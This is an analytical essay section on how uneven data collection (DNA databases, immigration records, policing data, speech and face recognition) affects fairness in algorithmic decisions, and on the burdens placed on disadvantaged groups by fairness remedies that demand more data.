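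Murphy and Tong (2020) asked US states for the racial make-up of their DNA databases and separately estimated it from each state's rules on whose DNA to collect. From both methods, *The Racial Composition of Forensic DNA Databases* concluded that authorities collect Black people's DNA at two to three times the rate for White people. Critics also need group labels to prove that a database is unequal, and published figures are still incomplete. *National and state-level datasets of United States forensic DNA databases 2001–2025* (2025) could give racial composition only for states that had reported it. In *Failure to properly record ethnicity on DNA database is ‘concerning’*, Jacques (2025) reported that police in Scotland had recorded ethnicity so poorly that the biometrics commissioner could not tell whether any group was over-represented.

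Child protection files also cover some groups more than others. *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children* (Kim, Wildeman and colleagues, 2017) estimated that 53% of Black children in the US go through a maltreatment investigation before age 18, compared with 28% of White children and 10% of Asian children. Poor families also leave more records than rich ones for the same behaviour. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses records from public services to score calls about possible child neglect. A parent who gets addiction treatment at a public clinic appears in those records, while one who pays for private treatment may not.

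The fastest growth has been in immigration. For the first two decades of the FBI's national DNA system, the federal government held about 25,000 profiles of noncitizens, according to Wyden (2025), a US senator's letter to the departments responsible. In 2020 the Justice Department ended an exemption that had let immigration authorities forgo routine DNA collection. Biometric Update's *Genetic privacy erodes as millions of DNA profiles are entered* reports that the index of detainees' DNA reached 2.35 million profiles by December 2024 and passed 2.6 million the following spring.

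Many of these people were not suspected of any crime. Criminal Legal News' *DHS Has Been Quietly Collecting DNA From US Citizens for Years* reports that officials took 97% of the profiles under civil, not criminal, powers. The border agency had said that it normally collected DNA only from people aged 14 to 79, but it sent the FBI profiles of 492 children under 14 between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Immigration enforcement drives surge in FBI DNA database*. The Georgetown Law Center on Privacy and Technology's *Raiding the Genome* (2024) calls the programme an abuse of immigration powers to stockpile DNA for future policing. Cooper's description of data collection as surveillance applies literally to this programme.

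### Medical and speech records

Black people are over-represented in the DNA databases that police search and almost absent from the genetic studies that medical researchers use to predict disease. Police profiles can't fill the gap in medical research, because they cover only a few stretches of DNA, chosen to tell people apart and not to reveal their health.

Predictions are less accurate for groups missing from the data. *Clinical Use of Current Polygenic Risk Scores May Exacerbate Health Disparities* (Martin et al., 2019) examined scores that combine many genetic variants to predict traits such as height or blood pressure. The scores were about 78% less accurate for people of African ancestry than for people of European ancestry. Much of this gap comes from building the scores on European data. The variants that researchers measure are often only markers for nearby variants that affect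 the trait, and a marker that works in one population may not work in another.

Speech recognition has had a similar problem. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested transcription programs from five large companies on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers. The programs got 35% of the words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, and the researchers thought the likely cause was too few recordings of Black speakers in the training data. Those programs are now old. At about the same time, The Intercept reported that US prisons, where Black people are heavily over-represented, were building databases of prisoners' voices to identify who was speaking on the phone. Prisons were therefore collecting more recordings of Black speakers while the companies probably had too few.

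The premise therefore holds only for some institutions. Disadvantaged groups tend to be over-recorded by institutions that can punish them or ration help to them, and under-recorded by institutions that study or serve them. The lender from the opening example belongs mostly with the second kind, since group B's credit files are thin. Cooper and Abrams can't assume that the lender has too much data on group B just because the police do.

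They could fairly reply that being recorded less in one place doesn't make up for being recorded more in another. A man whom police search every month gains nothing from being missing from a genomic study. He may also have good reason to refuse to join the study, because his data could end up with the institutions that already watch him, as happened with tax and benefit records. Being under-recorded is a reason to consider collecting more data, but it doesn't settle who should hold it.

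### How more exposure produces more false alerts

Heavier recording can cause innocent people to be wrongly suspected. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) models a system that checks everyone against a list of suspicious facts, such as having been near a crime scene or having called a certain number, and flags anyone who matches enough of them. Innocent people match some of these facts by coincidence, and the more facts the system holds about a person, the more likely such matches become.

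If there are *k* facts and an innocent person matches each with probability *p*, the expected number of chance matches is

λ = kp

When *k* is large and *p* is small, the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly *j* matches is e^(−λ)λ^j / j!.

Pollanen's example has two neighbourhoods, 100 facts and a rule that flags anyone with three or more matches. In the lightly watched neighbourhood *p* is 0.005, so λ is 0.5. In the heavily watched one *p* is 0.02, so λ is 2. For every 1,000 innocent residents, the formula gives:

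| Chance matches | Lightly watched | Heavily watched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 607 | 135 |
| One | 303 | 271 |
| Two | 76 | 271 |
| Three or more (flagged) | 14 | 323 |

Nobody in either neighbourhood has done anything wrong. The system holds four times as many records that look incriminating by coincidence about people in the second neighbourhood, but it wrongly flags about 23 times as many of them. With 100,000 people in each neighbourhood, that is about 1,400 false alerts in the first and 32,300 in the second.

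A stricter rule reduces false alerts in both neighbourhoods but increases the ratio between them. If the system requires five matches, the same formula gives about 0.2 false alerts per 1,000 in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 53 in the other, a ratio of roughly 300.

Using different thresholds for the two neighbourhoods can nearly remove the disparity, so Pollanen goes too far in concluding that only equal surveillance can remove it. If the rule stays at three matches in the lightly watched neighbourhood and rises to six in the other, the false alert rates become 1.4% and 1.7%. Pollanen grants that separate thresholds might equalise the rates but objects that they merely encode the unequal exposure. It seems right for thresholds to do so, since three matches are weaker evidence against someone who has been watched four times as closely. The more practical difficulty is that the system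 needs data on how closely it has watched each person, and that laws or institutions may not allow different rules for different groups.

The model also applies poorly to lending, because in it each extra fact can only count against a person, whereas a rent record can raise an applicant's score. Nor does it apply well to DNA databases. A full DNA profile has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching a stranger, so adding a million people to a database produces hardly any coincidental matches. An unequal DNA database mainly makes some people easier to trace. The model applies best to watchlists and fraud checks, but Pollanen has not tested it on data from a real surveillance system.

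### Patrols that follow their own records

Police records can mislead the programs that learn from them, because they reflect where officers looked as well as where crimes happened. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national survey. The estimated users were spread across much of the city, while the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few mostly non-White and low-income areas.

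They then used the Oakland records to simulate patrols directed each day of 2011 by the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police. The algorithm repeatedly selected the areas with the most recorded drug crime, and would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people. In another simulation, they assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm then rated those places as steadily more likely to have more crime than others.

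*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains this with an urn model. The urn contains balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends a patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol discovers a crime, that person adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 balls for one and 40 for the other. On average, the first neighbourhood will keep getting 60% of the patrols and producing 60% of the discoveries, so the records seem to confirm the split, and it does not tend back towards half. If patrols discover crime slightly more often in one neighbourhood, say on 10% of visits instead of 9%, that neighbourhood eventually gets almost all the patrols. More data then makes the error larger and harder to detect,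 because the program hardly sends patrols to the other neighbourhood.

Ensign and colleagues correct for uneven patrols by giving less weight to discoveries in places that police visit more. If one of two neighbourhoods gets 80% of the visits, each discovery there should count a quarter as much as a discovery in the other. With discovery rates of 10% and 9%, the split of visits then settles at about 53 to 47. The correction requires a record of where the police went, but no extra data about residents.

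Real policing may be less bad than these models predict. PredPol said that its predictions relied on crimes that victims report, and did not use drug crimes or arrests. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) compared patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by human analysts' maps, and found no significant difference in the racial mix of the people arrested. Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol. The trial can't show whether both methods were equally skewed, but it counts against the idea that the algorithm rapidly made any skew worse.

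Victims' reports are also incomplete. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá, using a survey of how often victims in each district went to the police. In the simulation, a program trained only on victims' reports assigned too few patrols to districts where victims reported less, so under-recording reduced those residents' protection.

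A lender's feedback loop leaves it with too few records about the people it distrusts, because each good applicant it rejects from group B is also a missing training record. Police, by contrast, produce too many records about the people they suspect.

### Staying away from institutions that keep records

Over-recording in one place can also cause under-recording in another. The sociologist Sarah Brayne (2014) tested this in *Surveillance and System Avoidance*, using two large national surveys that followed young people in the US into adulthood. Brayne compared people who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or jailed with people who had no such contact, and adjusted for differences in background and behaviour.

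People who had been in contact with the criminal justice system were less likely to get medical care when they needed it, to have a bank account, to have a job or to be in education, all of which involve institutions that keep formal records. They were no less likely to volunteer or to take part in religious groups, which mostly don't keep such records. If they were simply more isolated or less organised, one would expect them to do less of these too.

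That comparison makes avoidance plausible but doesn't prove it. Employers often reject people with criminal records, so the difference in employment may reflect employers' decisions rather than avoidance by job seekers. Medical care is better evidence because clinics rarely ask about convictions, but people who have been to prison are also more likely to lack insurance. Even people who had only been stopped by police used these institutions less, which is harder to explain by rejection because a stop alone seldom shows up in a background check.

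The evidence on immigrants comes closer to showing cause and effect. Between 2008 and 2013 the US government introduced Secure Communities, county by county. The programme checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested against immigration records. Alsan and Yang, in *Fear and the Safety Net* (2018), compared places that had the programme with places that did not have it yet. After it began, Hispanic citizens used food assistance and government-supported health insurance less than one would otherwise expect. Citizens can't be deported, so they were probably afraid of exposing relatives or friends.

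In a survey by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said that someone in the family had avoided a public benefit in 2018 for fear of harming their chances of getting a green card. In a 2025 survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, and the New York Times, 41% of immigrant adults said they worried that they or a relative could be detained or deported, up from 26% in 2023. Some, most often those without legal status, said they were avoiding medical care because of this worry.

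Some people who fear an institution still choose to deal with it. The sociologist Asad L. Asad interviewed Latino immigrant families in Dallas for *Engage and Evade* (2023) and found that parents without legal status often chose carefully which records to create. Having no record was sometimes riskier for them than having one. They filed taxes and took their children to the doctor, partly because they hoped these records would one day show an immigration judge that they were responsible, or would at least keep child protection officials away.

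This makes missing data harder to fix than the technical papers assume. A hospital that asks an under-recorded group for more data will hear mainly from members who feel safe enough to answer or who expect the record to help them. If the members who don't answer also differ in health, the extra records will misrepresent the group, and the program may look accurate for the group even though its sickest members never came in.

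## Whether it is unfair to ask more of the disadvantaged group

Suppose the lender asks only group B's applicants for a year of bank statements, and wrongful rejections in group B fall to group A's level. The lender now treats both groups alike by the equal opportunity test. But applicants in group B had to disclose their bank statements to get the accuracy that applicants in group A get without doing so, and error rates don't measure this extra demand. Cooper and Abrams consider the demand unfair, and their objection would hold even if nobody misused the statements.

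### What it costs to hand over data

People who give data spend time, lose privacy, and risk having the data misused or being misdescribed by it. They may have to find documents, travel to a bank branch and wait for a reply. They lose privacy as soon as a loan officer can see payments to a therapist or a mosque, even if nothing more happens. Their data may be stolen, or reused for another purpose, as when taxpayers' addresses were sent to immigration officers. And if three flatmates pay their rent through one person's account, that person will seem to earn and spend far more than they do.

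For person *i* and feature *j*, the total is

cᵢⱼ = time + privacy + (chance of misuse × harm) + (chance of misdescription × harm)

The same request can burden one person much more than another. Suppose two applicants must provide bank statements. One downloads them at home. The other misses work to collect them from a branch, shares the account with several relatives, and lives with someone the government could deport.

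| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | $5 | $40 |
| Privacy | $10 | $10 |
| Misuse | 0.1% × $5,000 = $5 | 0.1% × $200,000 = $200 |
| Misdescription | 1% × $500 = $5 | 5% × $500 = $25 |
| Total | $25 | $275 |

Putting a price on a deportation is crude. But both applicants sent the same document, so counting documents would miss the difference in their burdens.

### The argument

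Cooper and Abrams make their case in a few paragraphs. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. Giving data costs the person who gives it.
2. The remedy takes extra data mainly from the disadvantaged group.
3. Institutions already watch that group more.
4. A fairness remedy that adds costs only to the disadvantaged group is, to that extent, unfair.

If all four are true, the remedy creates an unfairness that its own measure of fairness leaves out. The words "to that extent" leave open whether the remedy still makes things fairer overall. Cooper and Abrams call what remains "residual unfairness".

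The premise about existing surveillance is true of police and welfare agencies but often false of lenders and medical researchers. The argument doesn't depend on it, though. A group that nobody had ever watched could still complain about having to disclose more data than others to get the same accuracy. Existing surveillance makes the complaint stronger, because each new disclosure is riskier when an official can combine it with the person's other records.

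### One cost for everybody

Some researchers have built the cost of giving data into their methods. Bakker, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2019), in *On Fairness in Budget-Constrained Decision Making*, gave each feature its own cost, cⱼ, which could stand for money or privacy and could fall on the lender or the applicant. A lender using their method limits the average cost per applicant. To decide what to ask for next, it estimates how far each feature would move the applicant's predicted chance of repaying, and divides by the cost:

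value of asking for feature *j* = expected change in the estimate / cⱼ

Suppose a lender can ask for bank statements, which would probably move its estimate by 12 points and impose 3 units of burden on the applicant, or for proof of rent, which would probably move it by 5 points and impose 1 unit. The lender asks for proof of rent, because that moves the estimate by 5 points per unit of burden and the statements move it by only 4. But one applicant sublets a room informally, and asking for a letter to prove the rent might lead to eviction. If the letter imposes 5 units of burden on this applicant, it moves the estimate by only 1 point per unit, and the lender should ask for the statements. The lender still asks for the letter, because Bakker and colleagues assume that a feature, such as proof of rent, burdens everyone equally.

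Cooper and Abrams criticise this assumption with the example of transgender people disclosing their gender identity. They add that such unequal burdens are arguably why the law needs protected traits at all.

A small mathematical fix would be to replace cⱼ with cᵢⱼ, a separate cost for each person. This is awkward in practice because a lender can't apply a higher cost to asking transgender people about gender unless it knows who is transgender. It could instead assign every applicant the highest cost anyone would face, but then it would rarely ask. Or it could let applicants choose between documents that are about equally informative. The subletting applicant could then send bank statements without explaining why, provided the lender didn't treat the choice as suspicious.

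Research on the underlying technique, called active feature acquisition, still makes the simpler assumption that a given feature costs the same to collect from everyone. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, and *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) both assign costs this way. Neither is about fairness, but a lender whose software was based on this research would inherit the assumption.

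### Models that reveal whose records they learned from

People who contribute training records can also face a privacy risk. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's details enters them into a trained model and checks how confident its prediction is. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker can guess whether the person's record was among them. If the records came from an HIV clinic, a correct guess reveals that the person was a patient there.

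In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri reported that training a model to satisfy a fairness constraint can make these attacks more successful against the disadvantaged group. To even out the error rates, the training program has to fit that group's records more closely, partly memorising them. The more biased the original data were, the more privacy the group lost.

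In *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (2024), Huan Tian and colleagues found that the usual privacy attacks worked badly against fairness-adjusted models that make yes-or-no predictions. But an attacker who could query both the original and adjusted models learned much more by comparing them. An institution can make this harder by restricting access to the original model.

A more general defence is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that this noise lowers accuracy most for groups with few records. So a group might give its data in return for better predictions, then lose part of the improvement when that data is protected. Collecting more records from the group could reduce both the privacy risk and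 the loss of accuracy, since each record would have less influence, but it would also expose more people to the remaining risk.

### Who supplies the extra data

The claim that the remedy takes data mainly from the disadvantaged group applies much better to some versions of the remedy than to others. It applies to the group-level budgets of Noriega-Campero and colleagues and to the main case in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, a case Cooper singled out because only the disadvantaged group supplies the new feature. It applies poorly when a lender gathers more training records from a random sample of all its past borrowers.

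Individual budgets fall in between. Suppose the lender asks for more data only from applicants it is unsure about, who make up 150 of group A's 1,000 applicants (15%) and 200 of group B's 500 (40%). Someone in group B is still more than twice as likely to be asked, but 150 of the 350 people asked belong to group A. Lawyers would call this a possible case of disparate impact, meaning a rule that mentions no group but falls harder on one. Such a rule can be lawful if the institution needs it and a less harmful rule wouldn't work.

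The choice of fairness test can also shift the burden. In the 2019 method, a lender that wants equal false negative rates keeps asking until the estimate leaves the range between two thresholds:

½ ± ½√(1 − 4βμ)

Here β is the target false negative rate, which the method calculates from the estimates rather than final decisions, and μ is the share of the group that repays. Take two groups that are equally easy to classify, with a target of 15%. If 60% of one group repay, the lender can stop asking for data once an applicant's estimated chance of repaying reaches 10% or 90%. If 40% of the other repay, it has to continue until the estimate reaches 6.4% or 93.6%. The false negative rate is a share of the applicants who would repay, so the same uncertainty produces a higher rate in a group with fewer of them. The lender therefore has to collect more data from that group, even though its members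 are no harder to classify.

In *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) mainly use the same thresholds for everyone, so the lender doesn't need to know anyone's group. They argue that whoever makes the decision should bear the "burden of uncertainty", just as the prosecution in a criminal trial has to remove reasonable doubt. The comparison fails on who supplies the evidence. A prosecutor has to find it and the accused may stay silent, whereas a lender using this method asks the applicant for it, and an applicant who stays silent probably won't get the loan.

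In the same paper, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their method could increase the privacy burden on minority communities whom police already watch too closely, but they point out that the person who supplies an extra feature is the one who gets the decision. Collecting extra training records, by contrast, burdens members of the group who may get nothing in return. They argue that a lender that stops asking once it is confident collects less than one that demands every document from everyone. This fits the EU's principle of data minimisation, under which organisations should collect only the personal data they need. The UK regulator says that an organisation may have to work out the minimum separately for each individual.

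How little data the lender collects depends on its target error rate. Bakker and colleagues suggest that a bank might accept 1%. They measure error as the average distance between the estimate and the outcome, so the bank would have to keep asking until the estimate was above 99.5% or below 0.5%. That is often impossible. On the Mexican poverty data, their program was right about only 75.9% of households even with all 99 features. If its estimates are well calibrated, at least close to half of the households would supply all 99 and still not reach the target, so they would give the most data and get the least certain decisions.

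Bakker and colleagues note that an unreachable target can leave one group worse off than another, and advise making sure enough useful features exist. They also suggest that a bank could choose its target by weighing the average cost of a wrong decision against the cost of collecting features. A bank that did so would naturally count only its own costs unless someone made it count the applicants' as well.

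### Applicants who want a closer look

In the longer version of their paper, Dutta and colleagues defend collecting extra data. They grant that it may be an unfair burden when it amounts to surveillance of whole populations without consent. But they write that someone who applies for a job or a loan "willingly and consensually seeks an opportunity" from an institution that has controls for handling the data soundly. They argue that job applicants want to get past the CV check to an interview, where they can show their strengths, just as patients in pain want more tests. They add that the institution can always collect the extra features from everyone.

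It is unclear whether this was a reply to Cooper, and the two sides wrote at least partly without addressing each other's arguments. The conference version of the paper came out in July 2020, and Cooper criticised the work the same year. The longer version refers to the published proceedings but doesn't cite Cooper. Cooper and Abrams cite the conference version but don't discuss consent. In May 2021, Bakker and colleagues' admission about minority communities appeared at the same conference as Cooper and Abrams's criticism of the Bakker group's 2019 paper.

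The point about interviews is a good one, but it depends on what would have happened without the closer look. Dutta and colleagues also mention having a person reconsider an application before a program rejects it, in which case the extra information can only help the applicant. The lender's original system rejects 235 of group B's 500 applicants, 75 of whom would have repaid. The lender could invite those 235 people to send bank statements and make the same offer to the 380 people it rejects in group A. Then 47% of group B and 38% of group A would get the request, which is much closer to an equal burden than asking group B alone.

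One drawback of this arrangement is that the lender gives up the chance to find bad risks among the people it has already approved. Another is that most of those in group B who send statements should still expect a refusal, because 160 of the 235 would default.

A closer look is also worth little if the institution has already decided. Dutta and colleagues cite the Rooney rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for head coaching jobs. In 2022 the coach Brian Flores sued the league and several teams, alleging that the New York Giants had chosen someone else before they interviewed him. The Giants denied it. If the allegation is true, Flores bore the whole burden of an interview that could not have led to a job.

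Collecting statements from everyone avoids singling out one group. But it doesn't reduce group B's burden, since making people in group A send statements saves nobody in group B any time or privacy. It also doesn't equalise the burdens, because the same request can cost one person $25 and another $275. The best justification for it may be political, because wealthier and better-connected customers who also have to send statements will complain when the lender asks for too many.

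### Consent under need

Consent is weak evidence that a request is fair when refusing would leave a person much worse off. A driver stuck in a snowdrift may gladly pay a tow truck ten times the normal price and be better off for it, but the price may still be unfair. A family that needs a mortgage is in a similar position if every lender asks for the same statements. Under EU data protection law, consent is not freely given if a person can't refuse without suffering for it.

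However, the people who would lose the most by refusing to send data are often those who would lose the most if the lender knew nothing about them. Forbidding the request would protect them from pressure, but it would also leave them with a system that rejects one good applicant in four. Their need makes their agreement weaker evidence that the request was fair, but it doesn't show that they would be better off if nobody asked.

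Looking at who consents also leaves out people who never apply. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, by Nikhil Garg, Hannah Li and Faidra Monachou, first released in 2020, models a college that estimates each applicant's ability from several imperfect signals, which are less informative about the disadvantaged group. An admissions test adds information, which can help that group most. But some of its members can't take the test, because of the fee or the distance, for example, and a college that requires it loses them. Dropping the test can therefore make admissions more or less fair, depending on how much the college can learn from other sources and how many people the requirement excludes.

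The lender faces the same problem. Group B has 300 good applicants, of whom the original system approves 225. Suppose the lender now asks for bank statements and approves 90% of the good applicants who send them, but some people no longer apply because they have no bank account or don't want to reveal what is in it.

| Good applicants who stop applying | Good applicants who remain | Approved | Wrongful rejection rate |
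|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 270 | 10% |
| 10% | 270 | 243 | 10% |
| 20% | 240 | 216 | 10% |

In the last row, fewer good borrowers get loans than before the lender asked for anything. Yet the error rate has fallen from 25% to 10%, matching group A's, so an auditor who looked only at applicants would report a success. The number of good borrowers who get loans would stay the same if one in six good applicants dropped out. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, found that 10.6% of Black households and 1.9% of White households had no bank account in 2023. Both figures are below one in six, but they don't include people who have an account and are afraid to show it.

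Making the document optional helps only if people can tell when to send it. When Dartmouth College made test scores optional, its researchers found that some applicants from less advantaged backgrounds withheld scores that would have helped them get in. In 2024 the college announced that it would require tests again. A lender can avoid most of this difficulty by asking only the applicants it is about to reject. They know they face rejection if they send nothing, and those who can't send anything are no worse off.

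### Mortgages and medicine

Cooper judged that collecting extra data was almost certainly unfair for mortgages but perhaps tolerable in healthcare, and did not explain the difference. Cooper and Abrams's longer paper omits the comparison. The most obvious reason for the difference is that a doctor usually wants the same outcome as the patient, while a lender can use a bank statement to refuse the applicant a loan.

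That reason has more to do with how an institution uses the answer than with its industry. A lender that asks for statements only before rejecting someone acts somewhat like the doctor. A health insurer that uses test results to set prices, where the law allows it, acts like a typical lender. Cooper's verdict on mortgages therefore seems too general. Blattner and Nelson also estimated that imprecise scores prevent many minority applicants from being approved for mortgages, and a group might reasonably accept some burden to avoid that.

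### Whether a benefit makes up for the burden

Suppose the bank statements cut wrongful rejections in group B from 75 to 30, nobody stops applying, and nobody loses an approval. If the average burden is $45, the 500 applicants together bear $22,500 for 45 additional loans, or $500 per loan. A loan is probably worth more than that to someone who will repay it, so the group as a whole gains.

A remedy can benefit a group on average and still be a bad deal for its most vulnerable members. Only 45 people get a loan they would otherwise have missed, while the other 455 gain nothing from sending statements. Before applying, each person has a 9% chance of being one of the 45. The request is therefore worthwhile for the applicant whose burden is $25 if the loan is worth more than about $280, but for the applicant whose burden is $275, the loan has to be worth more than about $3,060.

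Even if everyone in group B gained, they would have to hand over extra data for something that group A gets without doing so. A shop with steps at its entrance could offer to build a ramp and charge wheelchair users for it. They might be better off accepting, but US disability law forbids such surcharges and makes the business pay. Cooper and Abrams's last premise rests on the same intuition, which seems right, that people with a disadvantage should not bear the burden of remedying it if somebody else can.

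Someone else can often take on part of the burden of providing more data. The lender could compensate applicants for their time, or collect the proof of rent itself once they agree. It could also accept more risk by lowering the cutoff for group B instead of asking for data, although the additional people who then default would be harmed too.

A loss of privacy is harder to shift to someone else than a financial cost, because nobody else's bank statements can show whether this applicant pays bills on time. The lender can compensate the applicant for the loss, but a large payment may put further pressure on people who need the money. So the comparison with the ramp supports shifting burdens away from the applicant where possible and keeping the rest as small as possible, but it doesn't show that the lender should never ask for the data.

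Medical research has faced a similar question for decades. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission issued in 1979, set out ethical principles for research on people. One of the abuses behind it was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed hundreds of poor Black men with syphilis for forty years and withheld treatment. The report's principle of justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives the benefits. Under this principle, researchers should not choose people because they are easy to reach or in no position to refuse, or rely on groups that are unlikely to benefit from the results. It also tells them to consider whether it is appropriate to place "further burdens on already burdened persons".

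Those rules do not bind a lender, but they help distinguish acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. A lender that asks group B for more data because its credit files are thin has a reason connected with the problem, unlike researchers who chose Black men as subjects for studying a disease that affects everyone. The benefits also go largely to group B. Buying old loan files on group B to improve a product that the lender sells only in group A's neighbourhoods would be unacceptable under the rules, as would choosing group B's files because its members are least likely to sue. The warning about already burdened people gives the lender a reason to look first for other ways of closing the gap, such as a better model.

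Leaving groups out of research can also be unjust. In 1993 the US Congress required the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the country's medical research, to ensure that clinical studies included women and minorities. The worry was that treatments tested mainly on White men might work less well for everyone else. Research ethicists thus came to see exclusion, like exploitation, as a wrong.

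### Surveillance as a constraint

Under Cooper and Abrams's proposal to treat surveillance as a constraint, the lender would

minimise the error gap, subject to: burden on group B ≤ *s*

where *s* is the most that the people affected should have to bear. This would make the lender state a number that it can now leave out. It also lets the lender compare different ways of spending the same burden.

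In the two-group exam example, closing the gap between error rates of 6.7% and 2.3% took seven weak extra features. If the limit is three, the squared distance between qualified and unqualified people is 3² + 3 = 12, the cutoff is √12/2 ≈ 1.73 standard deviations from each average, and the higher error rate falls from 6.7% to about 4.2%. The gap shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.9 rather than closing.

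A single feature could replace all seven if its averages for qualified and unqualified people were √7 ≈ 2.65 standard deviations apart. The squared distance would then be 9 + 7 = 16, the same as in the other group. The decision-maker could also request this feature only in borderline cases, where someone's chance of being qualified, given their exam score, is between 10% and 90%. About 21% of the disadvantaged group falls in this range.

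| Collected from 1,000 people in the disadvantaged group | Items collected | Wrong decisions | Items per wrong decision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 67 | – |
| One weak feature | 1,000 | 57 | about 100 |
| Three weak features | 3,000 | 42 | about 120 |
| Seven weak features | 7,000 | 23 | about 160 |
| One strong feature | 1,000 | 23 | 23 |
| One strong feature, borderline cases only | 208 | 28 | 5 |

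Each additional weak feature achieves less than the one before, but people give up just as much to supply it. The seventh requires about 270 items for each wrong decision it avoids. The approach in the last row comes close to equal error rates with about 3% of the items the seven weak features require. These figures support Cooper and Abrams's preference for a small set of high-quality features over indiscriminate collection.

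If a limit on data collection applies to each person, some people will need more than it allows before anyone can classify them accurately, as *AFABench* notes, and those people are disproportionately in the disadvantaged group. A limit on the average avoids this but lets the decision-maker demand a great deal from a few people. A limit for each person also gives the decision-maker no reason to collect less than it allows. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* points out that if features below the limit carry no penalty, collecting another never makes predictions worse, because the best predictor can ignore useless ones. The decision-maker would then collect up to the limit from everyone, including people whose cases were already clear. To prevent that, each item collected needs a penalty as well.

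Setting the limit at zero also has a downside, since it results in 44 more wrong decisions per 1,000 people than using the strong feature would. But the table doesn't measure how burdensome each item is to provide. The strong feature may be a full tax return or a medical file, and many people would rather hand over seven utility bills.

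## Facial recognition as a test case

If the lender learns to judge group B more accurately, more good applicants in group B get loans. If the police learn to recognise a group's faces more accurately, they suspect fewer innocent people, but they can also find and follow more of the group's members. Critics of facial recognition therefore often object to the accuracy itself as well as the data collection behind it.

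### The error gap, then and now

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. These programs don't identify the person, so the study did not measure facial recognition in the strict sense, although people often cite it as if it did.

Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women (4.4% of the people in one US government set), so a program could fail on them and still score well overall. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They grouped people by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale.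 The worst program misclassified the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Finding this disparity required portraits of only about 270 darker-skinned women, all of which were already on government websites.

The companies' systems improved quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Microsoft credited more varied training data, but it had also changed its classifier.

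In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many of them mistook photographs of two different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or Black as when they were White. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and White faces. NIST thought more varied training data might be the reason, but it had not studied the causes.

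The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives more recent figures for a program that British police use to search photographs of people they have arrested. An officer submits a picture, such as a still from a security camera. The program scores how closely each stored photograph resembles it and lists those that score above a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

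true match rate = searches that list the right person / searches for people who are in the database

false match rate = searches that list anybody / searches for people who are not in the database

| Threshold | True matches, everyone | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
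| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was more than a hundred times higher for Black people than for White people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the White rate is so low that it could easily be due to one or two searches, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

At a setting of 0.90 there were no false matches for anyone, so the police could apparently close this gap by changing the setting, without collecting more faces. But in the test, the program then found the right person 92% of the time instead of 99%. Its true match rates also became less even, at 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people.

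Raising the threshold seems to lose many more matches in police use than in the laboratory. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised it after learning of the bias in 2024, then reversed the change because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably wrong, but the laboratory had used mostly clear photographs of volunteers, and stills from security cameras are often much worse.

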